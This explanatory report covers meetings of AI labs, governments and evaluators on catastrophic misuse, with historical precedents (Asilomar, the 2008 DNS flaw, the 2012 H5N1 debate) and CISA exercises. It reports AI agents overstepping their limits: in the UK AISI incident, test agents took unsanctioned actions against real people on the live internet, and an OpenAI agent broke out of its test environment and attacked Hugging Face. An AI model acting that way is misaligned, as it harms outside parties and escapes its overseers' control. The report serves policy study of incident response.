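# Meetings of AI labs, governments and evaluators on catastrophic misuse threats

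## What these meetings are and who takes part

Meetings of AI labs, governments and evaluators on catastrophic misuse are working sessions that last days, called within days or weeks of a dangerous finding or an incident to pool facts. The labs are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators are bodies outside the developers that test models or investigate incidents, such as the research organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI by people to cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattack, biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars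 of damage, which they say is consistent with the definition in California law.

Such a gathering is a convening, a meeting for a stated purpose among organisations that do not normally work together. There were many convenings on AI in 2026, but as of early December no public account seems to describe one that lasted several days, included labs, governments and evaluators, and dealt with a real AI incident. In August OpenAI promised to meet national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs within weeks, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. That meeting would include all three parties, but the report records only the promise. White House officials met six companies on 3 December, but the official statement, as relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI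 accord on Thursday*, names no evaluator.

Private meetings may well have happened. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may lack the authority to disclose what they have told governments or each other. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that no meetings took place.

### What each party knows

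A lab knows how its model behaves and what people ask of it. Its usage logs can contain evidence that the victims of an attack cannot see. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, relaying an Axios story from October 2026, gives an example from South Korea, where a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The attacker reportedly asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data, which the banks' investigators could not have learned from their own servers.

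Labs analyze these records. In September 2026 Anthropic published 154 pages on nine months of misuse, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in the newsletter AI Central. But each lab has records only of its own customers. The hacker who targeted the South Korean banks reportedly also used models developed in China, and Anthropic's logs would not include that part of the work.

Governments have intelligence about who wants to do harm and legal powers to investigate and prosecute. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that labs lack classified intelligence on states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the labs' data on suspicious users and a full understanding of what the models can do. They see a symptom of this gap in how some labs publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but do not say whether the same model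 could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They suspect that labs have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they never had the classified data to carry them out. They propose partnerships in which staff on both sides hold clearances. An essay in War on the Rocks also complains that there is no two-way classified channel, and that White House guidance still treats partnerships with companies as a series of ad hoc arrangements focused on cyberattack.

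The US government has its own body for testing models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under an executive order of June 2026, participating developers can give government evaluators access to their models for up to 30 days, and agencies run the models through classified benchmarks before wider release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the centre is short of people and money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. (By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) A body of that size seems unlikely to be able to handle the technical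 side of an urgent meeting alone.

Evaluators can put the same test to several labs' models, which no lab can easily do for its rivals' unreleased systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a case from July 2026 in which the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The Insider reports 19 such actions in all, 17 by an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't be compared as rates without the number of runs for each model, but neither company could have produced even this breakdown from its own records.

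Evaluators are limited because they mostly see what a lab chooses to show them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". This access is broad, but less than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

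The division into labs, governments and evaluators leaves out the people who can fix weaknesses in vulnerable systems, namely the engineers at banks and water companies and the maintainers of the software those companies run. In the United States they deal with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and with information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), member bodies through which firms in one sector share threat information with each other and with government. Security researchers have long reached them through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public.

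### Four kinds of forum

Press reports use "summit", "exercise" and "talks" loosely for four quite different kinds of meeting. A hypothetical incident helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that in March a water company discovers that an intruder has been inside its pump-control network for nine days. Nothing has broken yet. The intruder's scripts look machine-written. Lab A checks and finds an account that asked its model for similar scripts. Lab B suspended a customer over similar requests in February and told nobody. A security agency knows that a criminal group has been buying stolen passwords for water companies. An evaluator has January test results in which models from three labs managed the same kind of intrusion unaided.

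A summit brings leaders together to issue a declaration. For example, ministers and chief executives might meet in June and name water among the services that AI must not endanger. The summit may bring money and attention, but nobody there examines lab B's records. In a real example from September 2026, King Charles gathered the heads of frontier labs at Dumfries House in Scotland and urged them to establish controls, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

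In a rehearsal, or tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented incident. Had these parties held one the previous autumn, they might have discovered that lab A had no telephone number for anyone at a water company, in time to fix this before March. Rehearsals differ in what they cover, however. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through different scenarios, but much of the planning among AI executives that NDTV describes concerns the public and political response to a disaster, including how to influence the laws that might follow. That kind of planning may not help a company warn a water company any faster.

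A standing channel lets the same parties share information continuously, without a meeting. Through one, lab B would have reported its suspended customer in February, lab A would have searched its own accounts for the same pattern, and the nine days might have been cut to one. A channel is a quick way to share facts but a poor way to work out what they mean together. It can also carry too many reports to be useful. Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents acted outside acceptable bounds. Nobody can forward all of those, so the members of a channel must first agree on which incidents to report. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common protocols for incident reporting, among other things.

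In a review of an actual incident, participants compare records to reconstruct what happened. In the invented case, the reviewers would compare lab A's log, the water company's log and the agency's file on the criminal group, establish when each party could first have known, and decide what to change. UK AISI quickly carried out a review of this kind after its July incident, though it was a single body reviewing its own incident. The institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it on 28 July and published a week later.

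*A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) divides similar work into three stages, modelled on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biology. AI companies first settle which events count as incidents, then promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, and afterwards the lessons are used to strengthen defences. The meetings described here fall in the middle of that sequence and start early enough to affect the response. For example, the four parties meet to compare records while the intruder is still in the water company's network.

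### Misuse by people, break-ins by agents

The example would be an agent break-in if the account at lab A belonged to the lab's own testing team and no person had told the agent to interact with a water company. In an agent break-in, an AI agent enters a real computer system without authorisation and without a human instruction to do so. The category became familiar in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

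A lab bears much more blame when its own agent breaks into a system than when a criminal misuses its model. With criminal misuse, the lab is a witness, though perhaps a careless one. If its own agent breaks in, the lab caused the harm and may become a defendant. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. Labs will probably talk more freely about criminal misuse than about break-ins by their own agents.

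Whether a person or an agent is behind an attack matters much less for the response, which is why the same forums cover both. The water company sees the same scripts and needs the same repair either way. On the first day it may be unable to tell which is responsible, and only a lab's records can settle that. Both kinds of attack also rely on the same underlying skill. One agent incident came from a test in which UK AISI gave its agents open internet access, with some safety filters off, to learn what they could do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

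Governments have drawn the same conclusion. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, plans a single reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This suggests that the system will take in a wide range of incidents, since the case was neither a break-in nor a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI safety framework, the EU's code of practice and state laws in California and New York all cover both weapons misuse and loss of control.

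A third kind of trigger is a weakness that a lab or researcher finds, with AI's help, in something everyone depends on. No attacker is involved, but the finder has to decide whom to tell. The cryptography findings of late 2026 are an example.

### What gets in the way

Four obstacles recur. First, labs compete for the same customers, and outsiders suspect that they work together on safety to protect their lead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller lab Cohere, makes this charge in the Greek report InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Second, an admission made in a meeting can be used in a lawsuit, and lawyers warn that coordination among large labs might breach US competition law. Third, governments keep secrets as much as companies do. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released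 it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Fourth, shared details spread, and a description that lets a defender fix a vulnerability is often enough for an attacker to exploit it.

### Five questions for each case

The cases differ so much in date and setting that they need a common set of questions.

Who calls a meeting affects what its participants can learn. A government can offer security clearances and some legal protection. A lab that calls a meeting about its own incident also decides what the other participants see.

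Official statements about these meetings usually list who attended, so readers have to infer who was absent. Evaluators are often missing, as are the people who run the affected systems.

How long after the event did it happen? CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that AI firms had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The law offers a yardstick. Zhang and colleagues set out the deadlines:

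| Rule | What triggers it | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 53 | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

All of these reports go from a company to a public authority. None of the deadlines obliges a lab to warn another lab.

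The information that parties share at these meetings can be a general statement of concern, a list of suspicious accounts, raw logs, access to a model or the details of a weakness. It can differ entirely between two meetings with the same participants.

What changed after a meeting is the hardest question to answer from public sources. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, but Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to check whether they did. A repaired system, a blocked account or a postponed release counts as a change if the meeting caused it. A commitment with a deadline also counts, once the deadline has passed and the company has kept it.

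## Three meetings on dangerous findings before AI: 1975, 2008 and 2012

Three older meetings are easier to judge than the AI cases of 2026 because their outcomes are now clear. Biologists met in 1975 over a new way of joining DNA, software engineers in 2008 over a flaw in the internet's address system, and flu experts in 2012 over laboratory-made viruses. In each case, a few people had come upon a danger they could not deal with alone.

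### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists call such spliced molecules recombinant DNA. Berg lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling an evening session there where about eighty people argued over the possible hazards.

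Nobody could predict how the new molecules would behave inside a living organism. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, with bacterial toxins and with sequences from cancer-causing viruses. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists at managing biological risks.

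*A Controversy On Tape* reports that the argument stayed within a small circle until 1973, when participants in a conference on nucleic acids decided to take their concerns to the public. On 26 July 1974, Berg and a committee of colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and a third journal. They asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The first put resistance genes into bacterial species that lacked them, and the second linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. They asked only for caution in experiments that linked ordinary animal DNA to plasmids.

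This moratorium was voluntary and was meant to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method for cloning genes and were among those with the most to lose from a pause, signed the letter although they were not on the committee.

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, most of them biologists, along with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. Three working groups had divided up the problem, with one each for plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Each group had to identify possible hazards and gather the available evidence.

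The participants agreed that scientists should build containment into an experiment's design from the start and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *CRISPR as agent* regards the four levels of physical containment that followed, with measures such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, as the meeting's most significant outcome. The participants also recommended biological barriers, such as host bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. An experiment with a tumour virus would need much more of both kinds of containment than one with DNA from a harmless microbe. Grading the experiments this way gave the biologists an alternative to banning or allowing them all, and most of the work could start again.

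The scheme became enforceable in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment and made compliance a condition of its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

Critics have objected that the Asilomar meeting left out deliberate misuse. The fears behind the 1974 letter were about accidents, and containment does not stop someone who wants to take a microbe out of a laboratory. Governments were dealing with weapons separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. But a treaty between states gave a laboratory head little help in deciding which experiments a colleague might copy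 to do harm.

Another criticism is that the public had no say. The scientists were setting rules for their own work, and journalists could only report what they had decided. *A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions that were open at the time: whether altered organisms endangered public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The scientists at Asilomar answered only the first. That narrow agenda may be why so many people could agree in four days.

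### The DNS flaw, 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make DNS servers accept false addresses, so that someone who typed the correct name of a bank could land on an impostor's site. Nearly every DNS server was vulnerable, regardless of who had made its software, so no single company could solve the problem.

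Kaminsky's warning reached a few people privately on 19 March, according to a timeline in *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008). Faber drew up the timeline for CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws. On 31 March, 16 DNS experts and vendors met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* reports that Kaminsky had told most of them only to get on a flight to Seattle. Some came from as far away as Finland, and many didn't learn the reason for the meeting until he began his presentation.

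They settled on a stopgap patch. A DNS server already protected itself with a random number that an attacker had to guess, and the patch added a second random number. By Faber's figures, this cut the odds of a correct guess from one in 65,536 to roughly one in a billion. The patch also concealed exactly what Kaminsky had found, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. Attackers commonly study a patch to work out what it repairs, so a vendor that released first would have put the others' customers at risk. The companies therefore agreed to release their patches on the same day.

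CERT then had to find everyone else who made DNS software. Its staff first sent a survey that gave no details and asked only who had written their own DNS code. They then sent an encrypted message with the technical description and the timetable. In all, they contacted about 150 vendors. Claburn (2008) reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that the patches came out together on 8 July, in a campaign involving more than 80 vendors.

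Kaminsky meant to hold back the details for about 30 days, until a talk in Las Vegas on 6 August, to give customers time to install the patch. They stayed secret for only 13 days, until a description of the flaw appeared online on 21 July. Its publisher took it down, but by the next day links to the leaked details were circulating in hackers' chat rooms. Someone published working attack code on 23 July. CircleID's *Kaminsky DNS Bug Disclosure* (2008) lists a report of possible attacks on 28 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed ones to 30 July.

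Faber also measured how quickly people installed the patch:

| | Home users | Servers in monitored networks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable at the start | 70% | 62% |
| Early progress | down to 47% after the first weekend | about 10% improvement in the first week |
| Later progress | little change in the second week | about 8% a week |
| When patching stopped | after about a month | after about a month, with 25% still vulnerable |

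Nearly half of the home users were therefore probably still exposed when the details leaked. Faber concluded that the 30-day window would have been long enough and that the leak caused attacks before patching was complete. The window would have been long enough only in the sense that a longer wait would have achieved little, because most of those who had not installed the patch within a month had stopped trying. Kaminsky told his Las Vegas audience that a majority of Fortune 500 companies had protected themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008). That may well be true too, since large companies employ people to protect their systems.

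The early secrecy did little harm by comparison. Faber judged that the long gap between the private warning and the patch added only minimal risk. The secret held for 14 weeks after the Redmond meeting, even though CERT was writing to dozens of vendors.

### The Geneva consultation, 2012

H5N1, a bird flu, had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it. It did not spread between people, but health officials feared that it might start to, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. An NIH institute had funded both studies.

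White House security staff saw the manuscripts and passed on their concerns, and the US health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Ehrlich (2014), who sat on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that its members spent hundreds of hours on the question. On 20 December 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods. *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. A month later, 39 leading flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments.

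The World Health Organization (WHO) then called 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. *WHO releases list of participants* (2012) gives their names and posts. By their titles, 12 worked in influenza or virology laboratories. Fouchier and the head of his institute attended, as did Anthony Fauci, whose agency had funded the research. The others included an editor from each journal, one professor of ethics and health law, and the NSABB's acting chair, Paul Keim. Nobody on the list held a post in a security service or in arms control.

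CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) describes an email in which Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, defended its secrecy and choice of participants. He said the meeting was closed because the group was reviewing sensitive unpublished data. Most of the participants, he said, had played some part in the research, had sent the original viruses to the WHO, or might help carry out a solution. He added that the meeting was never supposed to be a broad debate on research versus security.

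The group advised the journals to publish both papers in full after a delay, and asked flu scientists to extend the halt in the meantime. The altered viruses would stay in the two laboratories. Participants rejected the NSABB's plan for edited papers because they saw no quick way to get the missing details to the scientists who needed them. They set no end date for the delay, though Fukuda hoped it would last only months.

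Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, as CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that day. This is hard to reconcile with *One Study, Two Paths*, which describes a letter, signed by 22 scientists and officials, calling for full publication. The report of a dissent seems more reliable because Fidler, in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, also found that the American representatives had stood by the board's original advice.

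Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected to the group's make-up. In *The H5N1 Debate Needs Respectful Dialogue, Not “Education” or One-Sided Advocacy* (Sandman, 2012), he noted that bioweapons, bioethics and laboratory safety had only "token representation". He saw nothing wrong with flu scientists meeting, provided that everyone recognised the result as "one side's caucus". He also thought that the WHO could not be a neutral host, because it depended on Asian countries for virus samples, and those countries might stop sharing them if Western laboratories kept the findings to themselves.

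Sandman's objection is stronger against the advice to publish than against the discussion of the data. Flu scientists were the right people to ask what the experiments had produced. Whether the benefits of publishing outweighed the danger was a different kind of question, and most of the participants had a professional interest in the answer. Fukuda's narrow agenda doesn't fully answer the objection, since the group did give advice on publication.

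The delay in publishing the papers was more useful than Fidler, a law professor, expected. He thought the meeting had made no progress on the dispute, with the papers still delayed and the two sides still opposed. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented unpublished data in Geneva and clarified important points, and they then revised their manuscripts. The US government asked the NSABB to review the new versions on 29 and 30 March, in a closed session with a classified briefing.

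This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu.

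The minority read the same manuscript and concluded that the altered viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that health officials could make much use of the mutations soon. After two closed meetings with the researchers, the board still disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

*One Study, Two Paths* reports a more practical explanation for the change from Ken Berns, a board member. He said that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to those who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. The participants in Geneva had met the same problem six weeks earlier.

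In a letter that leaked in April, another member, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH officials of designing the March agenda to produce the outcome it did, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directed the university centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, and that nobody from frontline bird flu control spoke. Amy Patterson of the NIH denied the charge in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. She said the board's task had been to judge revised manuscripts, so it was not being asked to reverse itself.

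Her point weakens the claim that the board simply gave in, but it doesn't address the complaint about the speakers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Speed, attendance, secrecy and power

| | Asilomar, 1975 | DNS flaw, 2008 | Geneva, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From warning to meeting | 7 months after the published letter | 12 days after the first private notice | 8 weeks after the US board's first advice |
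| From meeting to result | 16 months to the NIH guidelines | 14 weeks to the joint patch | 11 weeks to the first paper |
| Who came | about 140, mostly biologists | 16 DNS experts and vendors | 22, mostly flu and health experts |
| Secrecy | journalists attended | closed, with the subject hidden from many guests | closed, with names and conclusions made public |
| Who could act on the result | scientists, then the NIH through its grants | vendors, then their customers | the authors and the two journals |

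The biologists could take their time because they had first stopped the experiments that worried them most. The flu scientists did the same in January 2012. Kaminsky had nothing to pause, since the flaw was already in servers all over the world and someone else might find it. His meeting was also easier to run, because everyone in Redmond agreed that the flaw needed fixing and they only had to work out how and when.

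Secrecy also suited the software engineers better than the group in Geneva. The engineers knew when it would end, and by then most of the people at risk could have protected themselves. Nobody could release a patch for a flu virus, so the group in Geneva could not say what would make the papers safer to publish in six months than in one. Its secrecy may also have protected less. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* quotes the biodefence expert Richard Ebright as saying that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. In Ehrlich's view, confidentiality also harmed the NSABB, because leaks and mistaken reports spread and members could not correct them without breaking their promise of silence.

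None of the three groups could legally enforce its decisions. The decisions took effect where participants, or their funders, controlled what the decision covered. Microsoft and Cisco could change their own software, and journal editors could hold back a paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said on the day the Geneva meeting ended that he understood the journals were to wait, although the papers had been on course for publication in mid-March. The software companies could not make their customers update their servers, which is why a quarter of the servers Faber monitored stayed vulnerable.

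In early 2012, before the NSABB met in March, the Dutch authorities invoked European export-control rules over the H5N1 research, as Ehrlich recounts. A Dutch health ministry official had attended the Geneva meeting, but the list of participants includes nobody from an export-control office.

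## Government exercises and joint tests since 2024

The engineers in Redmond and the flu experts in Geneva met after someone had found a danger. In 2024 the US government began rehearsing for AI incidents, and government testing institutes in several countries began running the same tests on the same models. Participants learned from both efforts, but much of what the Americans learned depended on people who have since left.

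### The two CISA exercises

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The organiser was the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that works with companies, other agencies and foreign governments to plan for cyberattacks. CISA's list of participants includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, several security firms, the FBI and the National Security Agency. It does not name Anthropic, Google or METR, but it ends with "other leading technology firms", which may include some of them.

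The participants talked through a cyberattack on a system that relied on AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which is normal for such exercises. It later posted the first scenario on its website. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included examining how companies would respond to a multistage attack and finding weak points in their information-sharing plans.

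Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters in September. According to Scale AI, more than 90 experts attended, including some from the financial sector. Its account does not give the exercise's length. This time CISA had a draft playbook to test, and it invited infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations. The June participant list had included no banks or utilities.

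Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the June exercise had helped CISA and the AI companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations when an AI incident happens. According to CyberScoop, he also wanted AI companies that were new to this work to share a vocabulary with the JCDC's older partners. Without one, if a lab reports that its model has been "compromised", one listener may think that someone has stolen the model, which the lab can't undo, while another may think that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, which the lab can block.

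An exercise is much less informative about whether companies will be candid. Nobody at OpenAI had a legal reason to hide an invented incident from Microsoft or the FBI, but a lab might have one to hide a real incident. The organisers of a tabletop exercise also give participants the facts during the exercise, whereas people in a real emergency may spend the first few days finding out what happened. A good performance over four hours is therefore little evidence of how quickly the same people would establish the facts themselves.

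The June scenario also had the AI system under attack, whereas AI systems carried out the agent break-ins of 2026. A lab whose agent breaks into someone else's system has to recognise the agent in that system's logs, stop it, and admit to the owner where it came from. Practice at being attacked helps with some of this, such as knowing whom to call, but it doesn't prepare a lab to respond when its own agent is the attacker.

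### How the playbook works

CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, slightly after its end-of-2024 target. According to CISA, about 150 specialists contributed through the two exercises. The playbook mainly advises companies on what information to send CISA and explains what CISA may do with it. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA does not promise any particular response.

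Suppose a bank notices that its customer-service chatbot has been sending account details to an unknown address. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The bank describes the incident, including when and how its staff noticed it.
2. It identifies the AI model and the other systems involved, and says who may have been affected.
3. It adds technical evidence, such as the unknown address and the messages that set off the leak, and lists what it has done to stop it.
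4. It marks how widely CISA may pass the information on.
5. CISA checks the report and compares it with others. If a second bank has reported the same address, the problem is probably not confined to one company.
6. CISA can then warn other likely victims, work with the model's developer on a repair, or publish advice without naming the bank.

The fifth step is the main reason to involve a government agency, because neither bank can see the other's report and the developer may not know about either. But the process depends on the first bank choosing to report. It also works better for attacks, which leave technical traces that others can search for, than for a lab's early suspicion about a customer. A lab that suspends someone for asking about pump controls may have only the person's questions to send, and it may consider those private.

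It is unclear whether any company has used the playbook in a serious incident. CISA would usually keep such reports confidential, so a lack of public reports would not show that none has. The agency called the playbook a "living document" and promised to update it regularly, which depended on having staff to do the work.

### What became of the team

In July 2025, six months after the playbook appeared, the JCDC lost most of its support staff because the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract with the firm ICF in time. The number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. A second unnamed source confirmed the loss of more than 100. The contractors did much of the unit's daily work.

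CISA also lost its chief AI officer in 2025 and had not replaced her by the following May, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Nor did it get early access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that many of the remaining employees were experienced, but that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Romans had said the 2024 exercise resolved that question. An agency loses the contacts made in an exercise when the people involved leave their jobs, so it has to repeat the exercise or at least keep the contact list up to date.

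CISA's budget request for 2027 would make further cuts, reducing the division that manages relations with outside partners to 62 positions and closing its international engagement offices, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). The agency argued that this would focus the division on supporting the federal departments responsible for each sector of infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that CISA can't set up information-sharing agreements without the division. His objection seems right for AI, because the labs don't fit neatly into an existing sector, and a department that looks after banks or power stations may have no reason to contact them.

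CISA was not part of the AI task force that the White House set up in the autumn, Geller reported in October (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The agency was still absent a month later. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

CISA still has a role in a newer channel called Gold Eagle. The White House announced this clearinghouse in July 2026, under its June executive order, to handle the many software flaws that AI models were finding. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists CISA as one of three managers, with the Treasury and the Pentagon. AI developers and infrastructure companies can report flaws voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real, removes duplicates, and sends the results to the software's makers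 through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT centre handled the DNS flaw in 2008.

If three labs point similar models at the same popular program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers will receive three reports of each. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes a White House official who wanted to avoid this wasted effort and described a joint team of government and industry engineers who would decide what to fix first. Many of the flaws are in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers with little time. The White House declined to say which companies were taking part.

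Gold Eagle covers only part of what the playbook was meant to cover. It handles weaknesses that somebody can repair, and a lab that has found one in a web server now has an obvious place to send it. The clearinghouse doesn't seem designed for a report that a customer is planning an attack, or that an agent has escaped from a test. For those, companies in the United States have the playbook and whoever is left at CISA to answer. (An information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which the White House proposed in 2025, might eventually take over some of this work.)

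### Testing the same model in several countries

The government institutes that test AI models formed a network in 2024. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed the members that September as the UK, the US, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. He hoped the network might grow into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He also expected the institutes' tests to begin in earnest with the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

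The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members included Kenya, but not Germany or Italy. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a trial run of joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download the model, so each institute could run it without negotiating access with a lab. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to stick to the facts in a given text, and its performance in several languages.

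The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results. In a hypothetical example, institutes in two countries give a model the same 100 hacking puzzles, but the first allows 50 attempts at each puzzle and the second allows 10. The model solves 40 puzzles in the first country and 25 in the second. Neither institute has made a mistake, but a minister who sees only the two scores might conclude that one country has a more dangerous version of the model.

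In the second round, whose first results appeared in February 2025, the institutes tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages (including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili). Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

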